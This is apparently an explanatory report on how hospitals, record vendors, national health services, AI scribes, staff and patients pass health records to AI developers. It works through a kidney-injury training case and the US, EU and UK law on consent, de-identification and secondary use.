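# Sharing patient health data with AI developers: consent, deletion and wrongs without harm

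## The question, a worked case and the basic terms

Hospitals, health services and the companies that supply their record systems hold patients' detailed medical histories. Some pass copies to companies and research groups that use the records to train AI models, for instance to predict which patients are about to get worse. Often nobody asks the patients. The practice falls under privacy and data protection law and raises ethical questions about consent. It also raises the technical question of how much a model retains of the records it was trained on.

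Leaks and exposed diagnoses give patients an obvious grievance. The case below leaves them out.

### The worked case

A hospital removes names and other identifying details from the records of 100,000 patients and gives the records to a developer (the company or research group that trains an AI model). Nobody tells the patients. The developer trains a model that predicts kidney injury and deletes the records after 90 days. Nobody ever identifies any of the patients, no data leaks, and the model helps doctors treat later patients. Does anyone have grounds for complaint?

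Four variants each change one fact and leave the rest alone:

- (a) The hospital leaves the names in.
- (b) An engineer at the developer reads some of the records. In the original case only software processes them.
- (c) The hospital had promised its patients that it would ask them first.
- (d) The developer sells the model.

The case is close to ordinary practice, apart from its tidy ending. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Early Prediction and Prognosis in Acute Kidney Injury Using a Biomarker-Aware Transformer*, built a kidney-injury model from the records of 129,731 patients at the University of Kansas Medical Center. Before the researchers received the records, each had gone through Safe Harbor, a US procedure that removes a fixed list of identifiers. They contacted no patients, and a university ethics board exempted the study from review because it involved only existing, de-identified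 records. The researchers also signed data use agreements, which are contracts governing what a recipient may do with records. These barred them from re-identifying anyone or releasing individual records outside the team.

A company has done much the same. King (2018), in *Researching patient deterioration with the US Department of Veterans Affairs*, announced that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would look for signs of kidney injury in about 700,000 veterans' records. The department had approved the partnership. King explains that DeepMind would receive the records only after anything that could identify a person was removed, and does not mention asking the veterans for permission.

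Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, is a good test case because the benefit of predicting it is easy to see. It affects about one adult inpatient in five, according to Xu and colleagues, and between 10 and 20 percent of those who develop it die in hospital. It is common enough that some of the 100,000 patients might later benefit from the model themselves.

The good outcome in this case is still an assumption. Xu and colleagues' model gave a patient who later developed kidney injury a higher risk score than one who did not about 85 percent of the time, and 78 to 80 percent of the time at three other health systems. The model trained on the veterans' records predicted 55.8 percent of kidney-injury episodes in hospital, and 90.2 percent of those that later required dialysis, according to the review *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?* These figures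 come from running the models over old records, so they show that the models can predict kidney injury, but not that patients did better because a doctor had the prediction.

"Nobody works out who the patients are" is a different kind of assumption, because it describes how things turned out. The patients may still have run a risk of being identified, and someone who thinks that imposing a risk is itself objectionable will find the case less clear than it looks.

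### What a record holds and who handles it

The European Health Data Space is the EU's scheme for sharing health data. Its founding regulation, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025), defines an electronic health record as a collection of data about one person that the health system gathers and processes to provide care. In practice, a clinical record holds standard codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs; results, such as laboratory values and blood pressure measurements; images, such as X-rays and scans; and free-text notes that clinicians typed or dictated. The notes can contain nearly anything a patient said in the room, including things about other people.

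Patient records contain a lot of data. *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* used the de-identified records of 216,221 hospital patients, including notes, and converted them into about 46.9 billion data points, or about 217,000 per patient. Xu and colleagues used only demographics, diagnoses, procedures, laboratory tests, medications and vital signs, without notes or images, but one 62-year-old man's thirteen-day stay still produced 475 separate events.

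Clinicians write records to look after their patients and don't design them as research data. In *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development*, Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch project that reuses hospital and general-practice records to detect kidney injury caused by drugs. They warn that such data often lack the quality needed to train AI, and that entries can lose their meaning outside the setting where they were made.

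Secondary use means any use of a clinical record other than caring for the patient it describes. The European regulation's definition differs slightly because it counts related administration and reimbursement as primary use. Training a model to help later patients is secondary use under both definitions.

The parties in the worked case are the hospital, the developer, the 100,000 patients whose records are transferred, and the later patients who benefit. In European and UK law, the hospital would normally be the controller, the body that decides why and how personal data are processed. Real transfers often involve other parties, such as a record-system vendor that holds the data on the hospital's behalf, or an ethics board or data committee that has to approve the request.

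### De-identified, pseudonymised and anonymous data

People use these words loosely. King calls the veterans' records "depersonalised", and Xu and colleagues call records de-identified under Safe Harbor "anonymous", a word with a stricter meaning in European law. An invented patient shows how the terms differ.

| State of the data | What a recipient might see |
| --- | --- |
| Original record | Ruth Keller, born 14 March 1961, admitted 3 June 2025, creatinine 1.9 on day 2 |
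| De-identified | Woman, born 1961, admitted 2025, creatinine 1.9 on day 2 |
| Pseudonymised | Patient 48213, born 14 March 1961, admitted 3 June 2025, creatinine 1.9 on day 2 (the hospital keeps the list that links 48213 to Ruth Keller) |
| Anonymous | Of 5,200 women admitted in 2025, 610 had a creatinine above 1.5 |

De-identified data are records with enough identifying information removed to meet the standard in US health privacy law. The US health department, HHS, accepts two ways of meeting it. A hospital can remove a set list of identifiers, provided it does not actually know that what remains could identify someone, or it can have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. HHS says of the risk that remains under either method, "Although the risk is very small, it is not zero". Once records meet the standard, the federal Privacy Rule no longer restricts what anyone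 does with them, so the hospital in the worked case can hand its records over without asking patients.

Pseudonymised data are records whose identifiers have been replaced with a reversible code. The term comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which Britain carried over into its own law. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2020), the British text, defines pseudonymisation as processing data so that nobody can link them to a particular person without additional information, which must be kept separate and under safeguards.

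Anonymous data are data from which no one can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. This test comes from *GDPR Recital 26*, part of the law's preamble. It covers the means available to the controller and to other people, taking into account the cost, time and technology that identification would require. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but pseudonymised data generally remain personal data. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office sets a similar threshold in *About this guidance* (2025), which asks organisations to reduce the risk of identifying people to a "sufficiently remote" level. A table of totals is the easiest example of anonymous data, but a row about a single person can also qualify if nobody could realistically trace it to them.

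The same file can count as de-identified under US law and as pseudonymised under European law. US law lets a hospital attach a code to each de-identified record so that it can later trace the record back to the patient, as long as it does not derive the code from the patient's details or disclose how to reverse it.

The same data can even have two statuses within Europe. In September 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on a case in which a body had passed coded comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) explains that coded data can be personal data for the sender but not for a recipient who has no way to identify anyone. The sender must tell people about the transfer even if the recipient cannot identify them, because the sender knew who they were when it collected the data. The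 ruling concerned a regulation for EU institutions that parallels the GDPR. If the same reasoning holds under the GDPR, a European hospital in the worked case could have to tell its patients about the transfer even if the data was not personal data for the developer.

These definitions are under negotiation. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that member states had agreed a position on simplifying data protection rules. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. The Council will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

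### How training turns records into weights

A model's weights are the numbers inside it that training adjusts, and they start out more or less random. The developer first converts each record into a sequence of tokens, each standing for one event, such as a diagnosis or a test result. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) describes a standard arrangement, with tokens for the patient's demographics first and then the medical events in the order they happened. This conversion loses detail. Ruth Keller's creatinine of 1.9 might become a token meaning "creatinine, top tenth", and *Representation Before Training* (2026) points out that no later step can recover what is lost. The model then predicts hidden tokens, either the next one in the sequence or, in Xu and colleagues' version, ones that the software has masked. Each prediction gets a penalty, typically the negative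 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. The penalty is about 2.3 if that probability was one in ten and about 0.7 if it was one in two. The software shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this many times across all the records. Xu and colleagues then trained their model further on stays labelled with whether the patient developed kidney injury. The finished model is a file of weights plus the program that runs them. It does not need the old records to make a prediction about a new patient, and its weights do not change when the developer deletes those records on day 90.

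### Harm and wrong

A harm is a setback to a person's interests, usually measured against how things would otherwise have gone for them. A wrong is a violation of what a person is owed, whether or not it leaves them worse off.

Suppose your neighbour takes your bicycle from the shed without asking, rides it to the shops, and puts it back undamaged before you have noticed or needed it. She has not harmed you, because you are no worse off than if the bicycle had stayed where it was. But she has wronged you if she owed it to you to get your permission. Someone can also be harmed without being wronged. If you had lent her the bicycle and then had to walk to work in the rain, you would be worse off, but she would not have breached any duty she owed you.

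Medical ethicists already apply the distinction to patient data. Raus, Mortier and Eeckloo (2018), in *The patient perspective in health care networks*, take it from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose four principles are a standard framework in biomedical ethics. Their example is a patient whose private medical data go to third parties "who do not have justified access". On the view they describe, the patient has been wronged even if she never finds out and loses nothing by it. Philosophers disagree about whether there are such wrongs. Even someone who accepts them could not assume that the 100,000 patients were wronged, because the example presupposes that the recipients' access was unjustified. In the worked case, whether the developer's access was justified is in dispute, since the law allowed the transfer and the developer could not tell whose records it held.

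## How patient records reach AI developers

In the worked case, a hospital chooses to give records to an outside company. Developers also get records from the vendor that runs a hospital's software, from a national health service, from tools that listen in the consulting room, from hospital staff acting without permission and from patients themselves. The route largely determines who decided to share the record and whether the patient's name was still on it when it was shared.

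### Hospital partnerships and licences

The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, gave de-identified patient data to 16 digital companies over two years, according to the Lown Institute's *At Mayo Clinic, sharing patient data with companies fuels AI innovation*. The companies wanted to build health AI products and services. Each transfer roughly matches the worked case, except that the companies presumably meant to sell what they built, as in variant (d).

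A hospital can send the developer a copy of the records under a data use agreement, or it can keep the records on its own systems and let the developer's software work on them there. Johns Hopkins, a hospital group and university in Baltimore, tells patients in its *AI Use in Patient Care* that it uses both approaches when it works with other centres. It says that, either way, an agreement requires that the data stay secure and confidential and that the partners use them only for approved collaborations. The choice affects what deletion can achieve. A developer with a copy can delete it on day 90, as in the worked case, but one that worked on the hospital's systems has no copy to delete and may still take the trained weights with it.

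The developer profits if the product sells. The hospital may receive a fee, a share of later revenue or discounted use of the finished model. Patients usually get a general statement, like the Johns Hopkins one, that data is shared under rules, but they can't learn from it whether their own records were shared. The US Privacy Rule does not restrict de-identified data, so a hospital that shares it doesn't have to tell patients more. Partnerships that shared more identifying detail, such as the Royal Free hospital's with DeepMind and the University of Chicago's with Google, have come before regulators or courts.

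### Record-system vendors

Epic sells the software in which many American hospitals keep their records, and runs Cosmos, a pool of de-identified records from hospitals that use its software. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes Cosmos as holding the records of about 300 million patients from 310 health systems. It also describes a family of models trained on the histories of 118 million of those patients, which contain about 115 billion medical events. Among earlier models of the same general kind, BEHRT used records from 1.6 million patients and MOTOR used 55 million patient records.

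Epic's models can generate a possible future for a patient by predicting one event after another. The predictions improved as the models and the training data grew, which gives a vendor a good reason to pool records from as many hospitals as it can.

Patients are further removed from the decision on this route, because the hospital joins a pool and the vendor decides which models to train on it. In the worked case, a patient could at least complain to the hospital that chose the developer. Here, a patient who objected would first have to find out that her hospital used Epic, that Epic ran a pool and that her hospital contributed to it.

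It is less clear who makes money from the pool. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, says in Healthcare Brew's *How safe are chatbots for health data?* that Epic is training its own language model on patient records and also sells data. She bases the claim about sales on a remark from a colleague at Stanford's medical school, whose team had just bought anonymised patient data from Epic for a study. That is weak evidence that Epic sells data routinely, and King says she has not yet been able to look into how Epic handles consent.

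### National health services: Foresight

In England's Foresight project, the developers worked where the data was held. The Foresight model also predicts a patient's next medical event. *Foresight* (2022) describes a first version that used all the available free text in the records of King's College Hospital in London from 1999 to January 2021. It also used the notes of patients with serious mental illness at a second London trust, South London and Maudsley, and a public American dataset from intensive care. A program turned the free text into structured medical concepts, and the researchers trained the model on the resulting timelines.

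According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, researchers at University College London and King's College London trained the much bigger national version on records of about 57 million people. The records held more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations, from November 2018 to December 2023. The researchers worked inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a computer system that approved users can log in to but cannot freely take data out of. The trained model stays there. Amazon Web Services and Databricks, two American technology companies, supplied the computing power, and NHS England says they could not see the data, the model or its outputs.

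NHS England calls these records "de-identified", but the American standard for de-identification doesn't apply in England. The campaign group medConfidential, which monitors the use of NHS records, says the researchers and the regulator agree that the records are still personal data. Under British law, that would make them pseudonymised.

The objections came from family doctors. In England each general practice is the controller of its own patients' records (Ali, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, 2026), so GPs are responsible for what happens to them. In June 2025 a joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said that nobody had told it about Foresight's use of GP data, which the practices had supplied for research on COVID-19. The BMA's David Wrigley was "unclear as to whether the correct processes were followed" (Digital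 Health News, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). The committee asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said that patients need to trust that nobody is using their data beyond what they have permitted (RCGP, 2025).

NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. It also defended the process, telling Digital Health News that a data sharing agreement covered the work and that a GP advisory group had reviewed the agreement. Staff check all results for anything that could identify a person before the results leave the secure environment.

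Both accounts could be true, because a GP group could have approved an agreement about COVID-19 research without realising that the research would include training a general predictive model. The disagreement is then over whether training such a model counts as COVID-19 research. NHS England describes the aim as predicting health outcomes after the pandemic, and lists uses beyond COVID-19 as a future goal. But the researchers' announcement (NIHR Maudsley BRC, 2025) gives heart attacks and new diagnoses as examples of what the model might predict. A patient who was glad to help with COVID-19 research might not have expected their records to be used to train a model for such predictions.

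Patients could learn little from the public record either. In a complaint to the Information Commissioner, medConfidential (2025) pointed to a single line in the 2020 edition of the NHS's register of data uses and said that it did not describe Foresight. NHS England, however, says in its case study that members of the public helped to approve and shape the research.

Foresight has not restarted, according to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026). The group says that the researchers' 2026 preprint contains no results from the secure environment because they had not asked staff to check any before the pause, and that nobody has submitted the project for approval. medConfidential, a severe critic of the project, writes that the pause was for "breaking the rules", whereas NHS England presented it as a step to take during a review. Outsiders can't easily settle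 the point because the review's report does not appear to be public, and the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it, as the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records.

No company has yet profited from Foresight itself, except perhaps Amazon and Databricks, which supply the computing. But commercial interest in NHS data more widely is large. Privacy International's *Patient data and the healthcare AI boom* notes that estimates of the data's value are in the billions and that the government's ten-year health plan treats the data as an advantage to build on.

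### Tools that record consultations

An AI scribe is a program that listens to a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. Doctors like scribes because they save typing. *What AI scribes mean for Cleveland patients* (Hack, 2026) reports that hospitals in the city say scribes give doctors more time with patients. The vendor has to process the recording to produce the note. The dispute is over whether it may also use the recording to improve its product.

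WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) reports that a mother known as Jane Doe filed a class action in federal court in November against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. She alleges that the hospital used an AI scribe called Abridge to record her children's visits without meaningful informed consent, and that nobody told the family it was recording. *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) adds that the visits included mental health care and that the recordings allegedly went to Abridge's servers, where the company used them to improve its products. Some parents who did get an explanation were allegedly not told about AI training.

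The hospital says it strongly disputes these allegations. According to the complaint, it had adopted Abridge in all its clinics by May 2025. That looks doubtful, because local television reported around then that about a quarter of its clinicians were using such tools. Van Alstin writes that the case has class-action status, but WHIO mentions only the filing, so its status is unclear. The mother wants damages and an order to stop the hospital from using the tool.

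If the allegations are right, this case differs from the worked case much more than Mayo's does. A recording contains the patient's voice and everything said in the room, and the complaint describes no step that removed identifying information before Abridge used the recording. What the patient was told also matters more here, because a family that knew about the recording could have asked the doctor to turn it off.

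Other patients have filed a class action in Pittsburgh, arguing that health-care providers' use of AI breaks Pennsylvania's wiretapping law (O'Brien, 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*). Patients may struggle to find out what a tool recorded. A Washington judge has ruled that they have no right to the audio (AMA, *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*). The judge reasoned that the audio serves administrative purposes and is similar to handwritten notes.

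### Staff uploads to unapproved tools

Patient records sometimes reach AI developers without anyone in authority deciding to share them. In October 2026 Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients that a worker had put their data into an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). According to the fullest account, *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), an employee of its Bayview hospital uploaded a spreadsheet to a public AI service. The spreadsheet covered admissions and treatment between May and September and may have included names, record numbers, dates and medications. The hospital had the employee delete the file and the conversation, asked the AI company to delete its copy and offered patients a year of credit monitoring.

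Credit monitoring is an odd remedy here, since the spreadsheet held no Social Security or financial account numbers. A patient might reasonably care more about whether the company had kept the file or trained on it, and the hospital's account does not make that clear. By default, AI companies train on what people type into consumer chatbots, according to Jennifer King, whose team studied the privacy policies of six leading developers. Business contracts usually prohibit such training. USA Health, a hospital system in Alabama, therefore forbids staff to upload patient information to any AI service that has not signed a contract with it as a handler of patient data, whatever the service promises about encryption or deletion. It also blocks uploads from its computers if they appear to contain patient information.

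The incident at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York is closer to the worked case. People there put radiology patients' information into AI tools for a machine-learning project, without the patients' permission and against the institution's privacy policies. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) reports that the data included diagnoses, treatment plans and record numbers but no names or addresses. Weill Cornell found no sign of misuse, but it suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and published a statement expressing regret for "any concern this incident may cause".

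Weill Cornell treated the use as improper even though, as far as it could tell, no harm had come of it. That doesn't prove the patients had a complaint of their own, because an institution can enforce its rules for its own reasons. Unlike the worked case, this one also involved patients' record numbers, which anyone with access to the hospital's files can look up.

Patient records can reach AI developers by accident, even when a study has ethics approval. Loma Linda University Health (2026), in California, told patients that a file from an approved study had gone to an outside AI platform by mistake in May. The file may have held record numbers, dates of birth and some details of orthopaedic care. Loma Linda asked the platform to delete it.

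### Patients' own uploads

Patients also hand over records themselves. Between January and March 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity all launched health products that can connect to a person's medical records. Christakis compares the five in *The health AI agent rush*. The products fetch records through intermediaries such as b.well and HealthEx, or through state health information exchanges, and can add data from watches and fitness apps. All were available only in the United States at launch. The records arrive with the patient's identity attached, because the product must match each medical history to the person it advises.

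All five companies promise not to train their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind the products, on this health data, and they keep health conversations apart from ordinary chats. Christakis thinks the promise is narrow because it still allows product analytics, quality improvement and other kinds of learning. Amazon, for example, describes training on "abstracted patterns without directly identifying information". The limits on which employees can read the data are vague or missing in four of the five products. No outside body checks the promises, and a company can rewrite its privacy policy at any time.

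US health privacy law applies to health-care providers, insurers and certain data processors, and none of the five consumer products falls into these categories. When a patient connects a hospital record to a chatbot, the record loses the protection it had under that law in the hospital. Its protection then depends on the company's policy and state consumer law.

The companies profit in different ways. Amazon can steer users towards its own clinics and pharmacy. OpenAI sells advertising on ChatGPT, although not in the health section, and Anthropic and Perplexity offer their health features only to paying customers.

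The promises also cover only the special health products, so when someone pastes a test result into an ordinary chat, the ordinary settings apply. OpenAI says that 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week. Jennifer King says developers can filter out phone numbers and Social Security numbers fairly easily before training, but that a person's description of her own diagnosis is much harder to catch.

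The patient chooses to share her records on this route, so part of the complaint in the worked case does not apply. How much depends on what she understood. A person who connects ten years of records to get help with a new prescription has agreed to that use, but she may never have thought about analytics or a later change of policy.

### The routes compared

The entries for consultation tools rest on the allegations against Dayton Children's.

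| Route | What moves, and in what form | Who holds it afterwards | Who stands to profit | What patients hear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital partnership (Mayo Clinic) | De-identified records | The developer, or only the hospital if the developer works on its systems | The developer, and the hospital if it charges | Often only a general statement |
| Record-system vendor (Epic) | De-identified histories from many hospitals | The vendor, in a pool | The vendor | Whatever their hospital chooses to tell them |
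| National health service (Foresight) | Coded records of about 57 million people, which stay in a secure system | NHS England, which also keeps the model | No company directly so far; cloud suppliers may earn fees | A brief register entry, according to medConfidential |
| Consultation tool (Abridge) | Recordings of whole conversations | The vendor, allegedly | The vendor, through a better product | Allegedly nothing, in Jane Doe's case |
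| Staff upload (Johns Hopkins Bayview, Weill Cornell) | Files with names or record numbers | The AI company, unless it deletes them | Nobody by design | A letter or public notice afterwards |
| Patient's own upload (consumer health products) | Identified records, sometimes with data from watches and apps | The AI company | The AI company, through subscriptions, advertising or referrals | A promise not to train foundation models on the data |

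## When the law lets records move without the patient's agreement

American, European and British law all let hospitals share patient records with developers without consent in some circumstances. In the worked case, an American hospital would have acted lawfully and owed its patients no explanation. A hospital in the EU would probably have had to tell its patients about the sharing. A hospital in England would have had to show either that the records no longer identified anyone or that it had a specific legal reason for sharing them.

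### United States: care, operations and vendors

The Privacy Rule, a regulation under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), binds health insurers, firms that process billing data, and providers that bill electronically, including nearly every hospital. It also binds their business associates, the companies that handle patient records on their behalf. A record-system vendor such as Epic is a business associate, but a developer that wants data for its own purposes usually isn't. Sherman (2026) points out in *The US AI health data collision* that federal law limits what hospitals and insurers can do with personal data for AI, while many other companies have far more freedom with the same data.

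Under HIPAA, a hospital or business associate may not use or disclose protected health information (roughly, health information that could identify a patient) unless the rules permit or require it (Code of Federal Regulations, *Uses and disclosures of protected health information*, 2017). But the permissions are broad. The current text, in J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information* (2026), allows use for treatment, payment and "health care operations" without the patient's agreement.

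Treatment means caring for a patient or coordinating that care. A doctor who runs a finished kidney-injury model on a patient is treating that patient, but training the model on the records of 100,000 past patients isn't part of anyone's care. Training fits better under operations, which section 164.501 of the regulations defines to include assessing and improving quality, as long as obtaining generalisable knowledge is not the main purpose of any study involved. So a hospital could hire a developer to build a model for its own wards and give the developer identifiable records, under a contract that makes the developer a business associate. The hospital would have to limit the records to the minimum necessary, but it would not need the patients' agreement.

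The law is less clear on whether a vendor can use a hospital's records to improve its own product, as Abridge allegedly did with recordings. Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces the section on business associate contracts, which must set out what the vendor may do with the records. A contract generally can't permit anything the hospital couldn't do itself. But it can let the vendor use records for its own "proper management and administration" and combine several hospitals' records to produce analyses for those hospitals. A vendor might argue that improving its product is part of managing its business. That argument seems weak if the aim is to sell a better product to other hospitals, but the regulations don't settle the question because they don't mention AI training.

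De-identification is safer for the vendor. HHS's *May a health information organization (HIO), acting as a business associate* explains that de-identifying records counts as using them, so a vendor may do it only if its contract with the hospital allows it. Once the records are de-identified, the hospital and the vendor can each use them for any purpose, subject to other laws. That contract clause is therefore very valuable to a vendor that pools records, and patients have no part in negotiating it.

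### Research on identifiable records

HIPAA has separate rules for research, which HHS defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A company can do research in this sense, though it isn't obvious that a developer that keeps its model secret is contributing to generalizable knowledge.

A hospital can ask patients for written authorisation. An authorisation for research does not need an expiry date, and it can cover future studies if it describes them well enough for the patient to expect them.

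An institutional review board (an ethics committee) or a privacy board can waive the requirement for patients' agreement. HHS allows this only if the use poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy and the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver or without the identifiable information. The researchers must have a plan to protect the identifiers and a plan to destroy them as early as they can, and must give written assurances that they won't pass the records on except in limited circumstances. Contacting 100,000 patients, many of whom have moved or died, may well be impracticable. It is harder to argue that a developer needs identifiable records if records without identifiers would train the same model. Because the test concerns risk and practicability, the board does not have to consider whether patients would have minded, and it gives no special weight to a patient's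 objection on principle to commercial research.

HIPAA also lets the hospital share a limited data set without going to a board. A limited data set leaves out names, street addresses and other direct identifiers, but under section 164.514(e) it can keep exact dates, towns and postcodes. Ruth Keller's record could go to the developer with her full date of birth and the day of her admission. Dates are useful for predicting kidney injury, which develops over hours and days. The developer must sign a data use agreement that limits who can use the data and for what. HHS requires the agreement to bar the developer from identifying or contacting patients, and to make the developer impose the same restrictions on its subcontractors.

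A patient can ask the hospital for an account of its disclosures of her record over the previous six years. HHS reasonably exempts disclosures she authorised, but it also exempts limited data sets. For research that uses at least 50 records under a waiver, the hospital can give her a list of all the studies that may have included her. De-identified records don't appear in the account, so a patient in the worked case could make the request and learn nothing about the developer.

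### Selling records

Section 164.502(a)(5)(ii) bars a hospital from selling protected health information unless each patient signs an authorisation that discloses the payment. For research, a hospital can charge a reasonable fee for preparing and sending the data, but it can't make a profit. When HHS issued the rule in 2013, it explained that payment includes benefits in kind. A research partnership could therefore count as a sale if the hospital gets discounted use of the finished model.

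The rule doesn't cover de-identified data, which a hospital can sell at any price. It also doesn't stop the developer in variant (d), who sells a model rather than the records.

### Why some records fall outside HIPAA

HIPAA protects information that can be linked to a person, and its drafters wanted to give hospitals a reason to remove that link. A provision in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) lets a hospital de-identify its records, or send identifiable records to a business associate to be de-identified, even if the hospital won't use the result. So the hospital in the worked case doesn't need its patients' agreement even to de-identify their records.

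The developer then has no duties under HIPAA. HHS's *If a CSP receives and maintains only information that has been de-identified* explains that a cloud company holding only de-identified data is not a business associate and that the Security Rule does not require it to safeguard the data. The same reasoning applies to the developer. If it kept all 100,000 records on an unlocked laptop, it might breach its contract with the hospital, but it would not breach HIPAA.

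One federal rule does cover de-identified records. The Justice Department's Data Security Program, which Sherman describes, restricts selling or licensing Americans' sensitive data in bulk to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. Health data on more than 10,000 people counts as bulk, even if it has been de-identified. A hospital that licensed the records in the worked case to a Chinese company could therefore break the law. But the rule exists for national security, and it gives patients no say in transfers to anyone else.

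HIPAA usually doesn't cover records that patients upload to a chatbot either, because it doesn't bind the company that receives them. Federal law has made these uploads easier. Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the 21st Century Cures Act penalises providers that obstruct access to records and requires them to support standard software connections. Once a company has the records, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against it if it deceives people about what it does with them. The Forum also notes that newer laws limit companies to the data "necessary" for the service a customer requested. If regulators read that word narrowly, they could stop companies from training on uploaded records, even if the companies' privacy policies allow it.

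### State laws that go further

HIPAA sets a minimum, and states can add to it. Several have done so:

- Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent if a company collects health data beyond what its service needs, and a separate signed authorisation to sell it. The act exempts information that HIPAA covers and records de-identified to HIPAA's standard.
- California requires contracts that sell or license de-identified patient data to forbid re-identification, under a 2020 law known as AB 713.
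- Texas's medical privacy law, chapter 181 of its Health and Safety Code, applies to almost anyone who holds identifiable health information, including developers.
- Minnesota requires providers to tell patients in writing that outside researchers may receive their records and that they can object (section 144.295 of its statutes).

Most of these rules cover identifiable records or consumer apps, so they would not affect the patients in the worked case. California's rule would give them some protection if the hospital had licensed the data, but it would not let them refuse the sharing. Minnesota's might let them refuse if a court decided that "health records" include records stripped of identifiers.

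### European Union: two conditions for each use

The GDPR requires two separate justifications for using health data. Under Article 6, a controller needs one of six legal bases to use any personal data. Article 9 also prohibits the use of health data and other sensitive categories unless one of ten exceptions applies. The EU's legislators included the second requirement because they thought misuse of such data could do people particular damage, so an ordinary business reason isn't enough.

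Consent is only one of the options listed in Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR. Under Article 6, a public hospital can often rely on a task in the public interest, while a private developer might rely on its "legitimate interests", which it has to weigh against the patients' interests. Under Article 9, either could use the exception for scientific research, which applies only if EU or national law provides for the research and includes safeguards. Article 9(4) also lets each country add its own conditions for health data. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024, for example, lets hospitals reuse their own records for research without consent, but generally doesn't let them pass personal data to third parties under that permission.

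Article 5 of the GDPR treats research as compatible with whatever purpose the data originally served, so a hospital that collected records for care does not have to show that the two purposes are related. Article 89 requires safeguards, such as pseudonymisation where the research allows it. The preamble defines research broadly, including privately funded work and technological development, so the developer's commercial motive would not disqualify its work.

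The hospital's failure to inform patients is a bigger problem. Under Article 13, a controller that collected data directly from people must inform them before using it for a new purpose. The exception for research where informing people would take disproportionate effort is in Article 14, which covers organisations that got the data from someone else. The hospital therefore can't object that 100,000 letters would be too many, although a clear explanation when patients were admitted might have been enough. The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on coded comments also suggests that the hospital had to inform patients, because it put that duty on the sender.

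Anonymising the records would not entirely free the hospital from these requirements, because doing so is itself a use of personal data that needs a legal basis.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, created by Regulation 2025/327, will change who decides whether patient data can be put to secondary use. The regulation came into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on secondary use apply only from 26 March 2029. For some kinds of data, including genetic data, they apply from March 2031.

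Under the new system, a developer applies to a national health data access body instead of negotiating with a hospital. Article 53 lists the permitted purposes, which include scientific research and, as part of it, training and testing AI systems. Article 54 prohibits other uses, such as advertising and charging someone more for insurance. If the access body is satisfied, it issues a data permit. Hospitals that hold the relevant records then have to supply them, so the hospital in the worked case could no longer simply decline.

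The developer would normally receive anonymous data. It could get pseudonymised data if it showed that anonymous data would not be enough, which it could probably do for a model that follows individual patients through their stays. It would have to work in a secure processing environment, similar to the one that held Foresight, and could take out only non-personal data. Permission to take out the trained model would depend on whether the weights contain anything about individual patients.

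Article 71 gives patients a right to opt out of secondary use at any time, without giving a reason, and to change their minds later. An opt-out affects only permits that the access body grants afterwards, so a patient who objects after the developer has its permit is too late for that project. Countries can also let public bodies override opt-outs for certain purposes in the public interest. Nobody has to ask the patient beforehand, but access bodies must publish information about the permits they issue, so a patient who looked could find the project, unlike the patients in the worked case.

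### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

The European Commission proposed changing some of these GDPR rules on 19 November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, the proposal would define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time and make it easier to use personal data for research. The Commission also proposed to excuse controllers from informing people about research when this would take disproportionate effort, even if the controllers had collected the data themselves. That would remove the European hospital's main difficulty in the worked case.

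Two further proposals concern AI. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a new Article 88c would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to build and run AI systems, and Article 9 would gain an exception for sensitive data that ends up in training sets.

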